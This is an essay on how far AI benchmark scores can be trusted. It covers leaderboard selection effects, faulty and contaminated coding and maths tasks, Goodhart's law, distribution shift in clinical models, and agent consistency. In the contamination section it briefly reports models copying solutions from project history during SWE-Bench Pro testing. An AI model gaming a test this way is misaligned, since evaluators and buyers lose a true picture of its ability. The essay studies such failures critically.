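Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had privately tested many variants on the Arena and could choose which to release. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release. In a small experiment, they also submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

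LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that LMArena published its policy on pre-release testing in March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants, subject to capacity. It also says that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer who keeps the higher of two noisy scores benefits from this noise. Willison reports that LMArena also said it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. This prevents a developer from advertising one variant's score while releasing another, but the developer can still release the variant that was luckiest in testing.

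LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage, and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the result depended on how much variation the researchers put into the simulation. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the platform, adds that the simulation mixed real differences between variants with random error in their scores. Benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find variants that really are better. In its own simulation, LMArena estimated the exaggeration at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fresh votes after release would reduce it further.

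Judging by these figures, selection among equally good variants probably produced a small advantage, though even that can matter when several models have nearly equal scores. LMArena is an interested party too, but its reasoning is consistent with the clinic example, where a larger test reduced the exaggeration. LMArena also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model received another 2,000 votes. Developers said little, and Particle.news' *LM Arena Defends Chatbot Arena Benchmark Amid Transparency Concerns* reports that Google DeepMind disputed specific numbers without giving details.

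There is some evidence that developers' published scores are not generally inflated. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran GPQA on models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that most of its scores closely matched those the developers had reported. A rerun can expose a developer who reported the luckiest of several attempts. But because it uses the same questions, it cannot show whether the developer chose a model that happened to do well on those questions.

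### Two votes and first place

A ranking doesn't show how large the gaps between models are. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change a leaderboard's top model. Trying every combination of votes would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models. They then deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the full ranking to confirm that it had changed.

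In a historical Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, deleting only two was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview into first place ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same OpenAI model. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a model ranked below fortieth. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a strong model is very unlikely to lose to such a low-ranked one, so each of these losses lowers its score more than a loss to a close rival would. Tamara Broderick, the paper's senior author, suggests in MIT's *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026) that some influential voters may have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention.

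| Ranking | Deletions that changed the leader | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The researchers deliberately looked for the most damaging deletions. Deleting two votes at random would almost certainly have left the leader in place. Removing 17 carefully chosen basketball games could also change the top team, yet few people would call the league's results meaningless. The finding is good evidence that the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied, not that either was as weak as the models ranked fortieth. A buyer should therefore give little weight to first place when the runner-up is this close.

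MT-bench was much more stable, perhaps because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, although it also compares only six models.

### Using one test set many times

Selection becomes harder to correct for when developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. In an extreme example, an engineer with no real classifier labels the vendor's 200 photographs by flipping a coin for each one, then submits the answers for marking. She does this 101 times. Whenever a set of answers scores below 50%, she reverses every answer in it, so that it scores above 50%. She then combines the sets by majority vote.

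After the reversals, each set is correct for about 53% of the photographs on average. The majority vote is correct for roughly 71%, because the small advantages add up. On new photographs, it would be correct only half the time, because the engineer has gradually learned the answers to this test from the 101 scores and has learned nothing about melanoma.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) call an analysis adaptive when each step depends on earlier results. Developers do something similar when they adjust a model's settings, check the score on the test set and keep the changes that help. A statistician could correct for the number of versions if the developers had fixed them all in advance, but that correction doesn't work when the choice of each version depends on earlier scores.

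Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout. Developers can use the training data freely, but can check a result against the test set only through the algorithm. If the scores on the training data and the test set are close, the algorithm reports only that. If they are far apart, it returns the test score with random noise added. The developers therefore learn very little about individual test cases, and can make a very large number of checks as long as they do not overfit too often. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a similar safeguard for competition leaderboards and tried it on real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a machine learning competition site.

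These results show that reuse can ruin a test set, but not how often it has. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet (10,000 images) and CIFAR-10 (2,000 images), two collections that researchers had used for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set. With 10,000 images, chance could explain only about one point of the ImageNet drop.

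The order of the models barely changed, however. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third, while AlexNet, a much older model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place. A line summarises the relationship well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

The slope is greater than 1, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. If reuse of the old test set had caused the drop, newer models should have lost more, since their developers had seen more earlier results on it. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder.

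In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) attributed much of the drop in accuracy to the way the new images were chosen. Recht's team had matched the new images to the old ones by the share of workers who agreed that an image fitted its label, estimated from about ten workers per image. The new images came from a pool with many poor examples, and some passed because the few workers who saw them happened to approve. Choosing images by this noisy measure made them look better than they were, just as choosing the best of 20 classifiers by test score makes that classifier look better than it is. When 40 workers judged each image, average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this bias, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

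The image studies suggest that rankings hold up, but they cover models from before 2020 and developers who mostly used the test set to choose between versions. Developers of language models can also train on material that resembles the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena data helped little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't establish an equal gain on the live site.

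Keeping the questions secret is a more direct safeguard and also reduces contamination, the leakage of test questions into training data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test Data* describes a programme NIST announced in July 2026 to test models on data their developers cannot see.

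## Whether a test measures the ability it names

More test cases reduce sampling error, and keeping them secret makes leaks less likely, but neither helps if the test measures the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give an example from American healthcare. Some programmes offer extra help to patients with complex illnesses, and software picks the patients by predicting what their care will cost, on the assumption that costs reflect needs. But Black patients had less access to care, so their past costs were lower than those of white patients with comparable needs. In one case, only 18% of the patients the software picked were Black. More records would have made its cost predictions more precise, but cost would still have been a poor measure of need.

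Social scientists use "construct" for a quantity that people can't observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. Need, mathematical reasoning and programming skill are all constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, whereas reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements agree. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher whose effectiveness score, based on his students' test results, rose from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year, so the measure is probably unreliable. Software that predicts costs could give the same answer every time and still be an invalid measure of need.

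### From right answers to an ability

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task, the metric, and the claim that people make from the results. One of the paper's examples is GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the answer key. Treating a GSM8K score as evidence of mathematical reasoning requires four inferences.

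| Inference | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The marking software accepted the answer, so the model solved the problem | The answer key is wrong, or the software misreads answers |
| The model solved the problem, so it reasoned | It had seen the problem or its solution in training |
| It solved these problems, so it would solve others of the same kind | These problems are unusual |
| It can solve problems of this kind, so it can reason mathematically | Mathematical reasoning includes skills that these problems don't require |

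A test made up of unusual problems can mislead even when it has many of them. Contestants in AIME, an American mathematics competition, can't use calculators, so the question writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on AIME questions would not predict how it handles larger numbers. Adding more AIME questions wouldn't help, because those have easy numbers too.

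The last inference can fail even when the test is sound. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, but think people should be clearer when they use it to make claims about logical reasoning. The problems also require reading comprehension, so a model that reads badly but calculates well could score the same as one with the opposite strengths.

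For the review, 29 experts examined 445 language model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These figures describe how researchers designed and justified their benchmarks, not how many benchmarks are misleading, since a test can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. Reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately, and the review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still described consistent practices for valid evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

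### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. A model receives a bug report and the project's code, and has to change the code to fix the bug. The evaluator then runs tests the model has not seen. Some came with the original human fix and check that the bug is gone, and others check that the change has not broken anything else. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after engineers screened 1,699 tasks for faults. Epoch AI was confident that only 5% to 10% of the remaining tasks were flawed.

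OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the bug report did not specify. For one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report does not mention, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the bug report did not describe, sometimes because the original programmer had fixed several bugs at once. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

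The 59.4% applies only to a set of tasks that OpenAI chose because models often failed them, and where faults were most likely. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, which is still well above Epoch AI's estimate. If no honest solution could pass those 82, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and some of this apparent slowdown may have come from such faults in the test, which make a model look worse than it is.

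OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while experienced engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable.

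These results are closer than they look, because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests are too lenient. Lenient tests accept incomplete fixes, which makes a model look better than it is. They were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agents. Excluding these tasks lowers OpenAI's totals to about 25% and 23%, near the top of the independent range.

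The best-scoring model on SWE-Bench Pro passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, but the engineers considered only 482 tasks sound. It must therefore have passed at least 105 tasks they considered broken. Lenient tests were the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so they cannot explain all of these passes. The model may have guessed some unstated requirements or remembered them from training, or the engineers may have been too strict.

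FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, had a similar history. Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed a second time, and about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrections and 12 removals in June, affecting 42% of the original 350 problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, so a reviewer can easily miss a mistake in the answer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections, so the errors had mostly made models look worse at mathematics than they were.

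### Contamination

When a model has seen a test's questions or answers in training, which is called contamination, its score partly measures memory. Researchers have checked for this by writing similar new questions and comparing scores. Bean and colleagues cite work in which models did significantly worse on new questions resembling GSM8K's, and they consider contamination the likely reason. Such a drop suggests contamination but does not prove it, because the new items may be harder, as happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set.

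A more direct check is whether a model can recite the material. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task and its solution, then had it prompt three other models over 15 turns to test what they had memorized. A judge model rated the answers, and another checked the most serious cases to make sure GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce fixes or exact details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the bug report and the original fix from only a task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a fragment of the report.

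This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the material. But OpenAI gives examples rather than the number of tasks each model remembered, so the audit doesn't show how many points contamination added. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since Anthropic's models had led SWE-bench Verified for most of its history. However, OpenAI reported contamination in its own model too.

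Contamination can also hide the effect of faulty questions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report did not specify. While working on the task, the model recalled that the parameter had appeared in a particular version of the software. A programmer who had never seen the original fix would have had little reason to add it. On such tasks, a better score may mean only that a model was trained on more of the answers. For this reason, OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

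A model may also find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Keeping test questions private helps prevent models from being trained on them, but whoever holds the questions could still use them for training. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath questions, and has access to the questions and solutions except for a set of 50. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them. The withheld questions allow a partial check, because a model that had memorised the others should do noticeably worse on these 50.

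Evaluators can also use new problems. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of previously unseen problems. In the same month, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on FrontierMath's main set. The difference is not good evidence of contamination, because the tests contain different kinds of problem and First Proof has only ten. The 95% interval around 6 out of 10 runs from about 26% to 88%. In September, Epoch AI's *AI in math* announced a benchmark of 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August, so there were no published solutions for a model to memorise.

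### Passing tests and writing acceptable code

Even if a question is sound and its answer is secret, the scoring rule can omit something users want. Programmers usually propose a change to a shared project as a pull request, and maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version. Maintainers care whether the change fixes the bug, but also whether it breaks anything else and whether other people can read and maintain the code.

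In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests by AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. METR counted code that failed the benchmark's tests as unacceptable and asked the maintainers whether they would merge the code that passed.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, all of which these projects had accepted. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, which would turn a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark's scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. Roughly half of the code that passed the tests would not have been merged,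 even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

Some of the rejected code was hard to read or ignored the project's conventions. Some broke other parts of the project or didn't fix the reported bug. Those last two failures are serious for almost any user, and they suggest that the tests were too lenient. Bad style matters less to someone who needs a short script for one afternoon, so a benchmark score can overstate a model's usefulness to a maintainer more than its usefulness to an occasional programmer.

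METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the style problems, and the models had no chance to revise their work after a review, which human programmers usually do. The reviews were also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers could not run the automated checks they normally use. All the runs used one harness, and The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that changing the harness can shift GPT-5's score on the benchmark by up to 11 points. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may differ for current models.

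METR also looked for the opposite error by having maintainers review 31 pull requests that had failed the tests. These covered 27 bugs, and the tests had wrongly rejected acceptable code for only one of them. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which checked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether they had rejected code that a maintainer would accept. Code that fails an unfair test can be unacceptable for other reasons. OpenAI had also chosen tasks where faults were likely, while METR covered only three projects. Even for those three, a finding of 1 in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

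### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people make it their target. A score usually depends on both the ability people care about and other factors. The ability and those factors may be correlated when nobody is trying to raise the score, but when a lot depends on it, developers have a reason to work on whatever raises it fastest.

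Suppose a team has ten weeks to improve a coding model. Each week spent on general programming skill adds 1 point to the model's test score and 1 point to the share of its code that maintainers accept. Each week spent on habits that suit the test adds 2 points to the score and nothing to the share accepted. A team that wants the highest score will spend all ten weeks on those habits and gain 20 points, but maintainers will accept no more of its code than before. A rival that works only on general skill will gain 10 points on both measures. The first team will then have the higher score but the model that is less useful to maintainers, although neither team has cheated.

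This differs from publishing the luckiest of several results, since a lucky model's advantage disappears on new questions. The first team's model would do just as well on new tasks of the same kind, because the habits that suit the test would help there too. Its advantage would disappear only if someone measured acceptable code directly.

Bean and colleagues describe a slower version of this process, in which a whole field reuses a popular benchmark and its methods gradually become suited to it. This can happen even if no developer intends it.

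If developers had been improving the score faster than the ability, the gap between passing tests and writing acceptable code should have widened. METR found some sign that it had. Merge rates improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. But the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release. The data are therefore compatible with a widening, constant or narrowing gap. Goodhart's law is a reason for buyers to be cautious about a score that developers compete over, but buyers can't use it to estimate how much the score overstates ability.

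### What imperfect scores are good for

A faulty test can still rank models correctly if its faults affect them all in the same way. Let $f$ be the share of faulty questions, $a$ a model's accuracy on the sound ones and $g$ its pass rate on the faulty ones. Its score is

$$\text{score} = (1-f)\,a + f\,g$$

Suppose a fifth of the questions are faulty and a model can pass them only if it has seen the solutions. Without having seen them, a model that answers 90% of the sound questions correctly will score 72%, and one that answers 80% correctly will score 64%. Both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 8, but the better model is still ahead. But if the weaker model has seen the solutions and passes 60% of the faulty questions, its score rises to 76% and it takes the lead.

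Errors affected 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, but Epoch AI found that model rankings were similar after it corrected the benchmark. The old scores would therefore usually have been good enough for choosing the best mathematical model, but they underestimated how many of the problems a model could solve.

Models with similar scores can also differ in qualities that the test doesn't measure. Of the 95 bugs in METR's study, Claude Opus 4 passed the tests for 60, GPT-5 for 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 63. Yet METR found that GPT-5's code was substantially lower in quality than the Anthropic models' code.

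To find out whether a score tells people about anything beyond the test, evaluators can compare it with other scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two long-established checks from psychology. Tests of the same ability should give similar results, which psychologists call convergent validity. Tests of different abilities should agree less, which they call discriminant validity. The simplest statistical model for this purpose treats a score as a mixture of a shared ability and a remainder:

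$$s_{mj} = \lambda_j\,\theta_m + \varepsilon_{mj}$$

Here $s_{mj}$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $j$, measured relative to the benchmark's average, and $\theta_m$ is the model's level of the shared ability. $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the benchmark reflects that ability, and $\varepsilon_{mj}$ is everything else that affects the score. If several mathematics benchmarks strongly reflect the same ability, a model's result on one helps predict its results on the others.

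Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. The software score is therefore more useful than the overall one to a company choosing a programming model, although a three-point lead is small and, as with any combined score, depends on which benchmarks are included.

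Agreement between tests is weaker evidence when they could share a fault. Jacobs and Wallach make this point about software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Several such programs use arrests as a substitute for crimes, so their scores would probably agree even if arrests were a poor measure of who commits crimes. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro both take tasks and tests from the history of software projects, and OpenAI found overly strict tests in both. A model that does well on both may be good at programming in general, or it may be good at guessing what the original programmers did.

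A stronger check compares the score with a result from outside the test, which Jacobs and Wallach call predictive validity. The evidence for coding benchmarks is mixed. In METR's research from early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without help. Those models and tools are now old, and a tool that solves half of a set of isolated bugs could still slow down someone who has to check its work. METR advises treating benchmarks as one piece of evidence about a model's real-world effect, and still considers them useful for comparing models.

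## How performance changes between test and use

Suppose the doctors buy the classifier, and its error rates at the clinic match those the vendor measured. It still flags 85% of melanomas and clears 95% of harmless moles. Over a year, the doctors use it on 2,000 patients with one lesion each, and 100 of the lesions are melanomas.

| | Flagged as melanoma | Cleared as harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
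| Melanomas | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Harmless moles | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 180 | 1,820 | 2,000 |

The classifier is right about 1,890 of the 2,000 patients, so its accuracy rises from 90% to 94.5%. But only 85 of its 180 alarms are right, so its precision falls from 94% to 47%. The cause is prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, which was 50% in the vendor's test and is 5% at the clinic. A short formula separates the classifier's contribution from the clinic's:

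$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false alarm rate}} \times \frac{\text{melanomas}}{\text{harmless moles}} = \frac{0.85}{0.05} \times \frac{100}{1{,}900} = 17 \times \frac{1}{19} \approx 0.89$$

In the vendor's test, melanomas and moles were equally common, so there were 17 true alarms for every false one. At the clinic, there are slightly fewer true alarms than false ones. If 1 patient in 100 had melanoma, about 15% of alarms would be right.

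A doctor who was told "90%" may think a flagged patient has a nine in ten chance of cancer, when the chance is a little under half. She should treat an alarm as a reason to examine the lesion or take a biopsy, not as a diagnosis. The answer "harmless" is right 99.2% of the time at the clinic, compared with 86% in the test, but the classifier still misses 15 of the 100 cancers.

The higher accuracy isn't reassuring either, because a program that called every lesion harmless would be right about 1,900 patients, or 95%, and find no cancers. The doctor would learn more if the vendor reported the recall and the false alarm rate, because she could then put her own clinic's prevalence into the formula.

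### When the cases look different

That calculation assumed the error rates stayed the same, but they often change. Suppose the classifier finds 95% of advanced melanomas but only 55% of early ones. The classifier's recall would be 85% in the vendor's test if 75 of the 100 melanomas there were advanced, but 65% in the clinic if only 25 of its 100 were, even with the same camera and the same number of melanomas.

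Distribution shift is any difference between the population a model is tested on and the one it is used on. The prevalence may change, or the cases within each category may look different, for example because melanomas are at an earlier stage or images come from a new camera. The correct answer for a given case may also change, as when doctors adopt a new definition of a disease. A doctor can adjust for a different prevalence with arithmetic, but the other changes require testing the model again on local cases.

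### Sepsis alarms in American hospitals

External validation tests a model on data from somewhere its developer did not use. A well-known example involves a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

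Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because this compares one patient from each group, a change in sepsis prevalence alone does not affect the AUROC.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of only 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

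Part of the gap came from a disagreement about which cases counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The two figures therefore describe performance at somewhat different tasks. The Michigan figure is more useful to a hospital that wants to treat sepsis early.

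Some other hospitals had results similar to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results for this model from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65. In one of the studies, AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external results from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

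Performance does not always drop when a model is tested outside the developer's own sites. Epic's index of patients at risk of deteriorating had an average AUROC of 0.79 in external studies, compared with 0.80 at Epic's sites. Its index for end-of-life care dropped more, from 0.89 at Epic's sites to 0.76 in external studies, but two of the three external studies covered only cancer patients. The third covered more than 215,000 people aged 65 or older and found an AUROC of 0.82.

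Epic released a second sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, after each system had tuned the model on its own past patients. The new model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures, while the old model's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases.

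| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers an alarm | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| False alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC and the fewest false alarms per patient without sepsis, but its alarms were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The hospitals' thresholds also differed greatly. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have flagged fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. The researchers suggest that the model is better at predicting sepsis that began before a patient reached hospital, and that sepsis is harder to predict in the complex patients at large referral hospitals.

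These figures leave out some patients whom doctors would care about. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, the model flagged about 42% of the sepsis cases there rather than 60%.

Precision also depends on what counts as one prediction. The table counts each hospital visit once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When the researchers counted every score and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, precision was 2% to 4%. A nurse who had to respond to each high score would have a much worse opinion of the model than an administrator who read the table.

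A model can change the data used to judge it. The study identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alarm may prompt a doctor to place those orders, which could make the alarms look more accurate than they were. The researchers think the effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change and the hospitals had already been using alarms from the old model.

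### When a person uses the model

Tests usually measure a model alone, but in practice a person has to describe the problem to it and decide what to do with the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this affects performance in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a web search or their own knowledge. Each participant considered up to two scenarios, and each group gave 600 responses.

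When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The group without an assigned model did just as well at choosing an action and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

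In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. The user's first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Command R+ had done worst on its own but mentioned relevant conditions most often in conversation, although the margins of error overlap.

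Users then chose among the models' suggestions only slightly better than chance. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. The models also made mistakes. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

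Neither of two tests without human participants predicted these results. The researchers gave the models 236 examination questions about the same conditions, and scores above 80% on these questions sometimes corresponded to scores below 20% among users. They also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated users did better than real users, and the two groups' results were only weakly related.

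The trial is limited as evidence about current products because its models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also imagining an illness, so they could not report a symptom that the scenario left out. Still, the study is strong evidence that a model's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to what its users will achieve, because the researchers tested the same models on the same scenarios both alone and with users.

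### Consistency from one run to the next

A user can also get different results by repeating the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve reliability measures for AI agents. They cover whether an agent behaves consistently, whether it copes with small changes in conditions, whether its confidence predicts its success, and how often and how badly it breaks rules.

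They measure consistency of outcomes by running each task several times:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t-1)^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task $t$. An agent that always succeeds at eight of ten tasks and always fails at the other two is 80% accurate and has a consistency of 1. An agent that succeeds at each task in four of five runs is also 80% accurate, but its consistency is 0.36. A company could avoid the first agent's failures by giving it only the eight tasks it can do, but the second agent would still fail in one of five runs at any task it was given.

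The measure counts any repeated outcome as consistent, so an agent that fails every time also scores 1. A company therefore needs to read it alongside accuracy.

An early version of the study covered 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The current version covers 15, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and corrects an error in how the early version calculated consistency. The agents attempted each of 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated customer service tasks from τ-bench five times.

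Reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed in another run, even though the researchers had set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. Most agents coped well with simulated technical faults, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task, and so vary more. Another possible reason is that smaller models fail more tasks on every attempt, which the formula counts as consistent.

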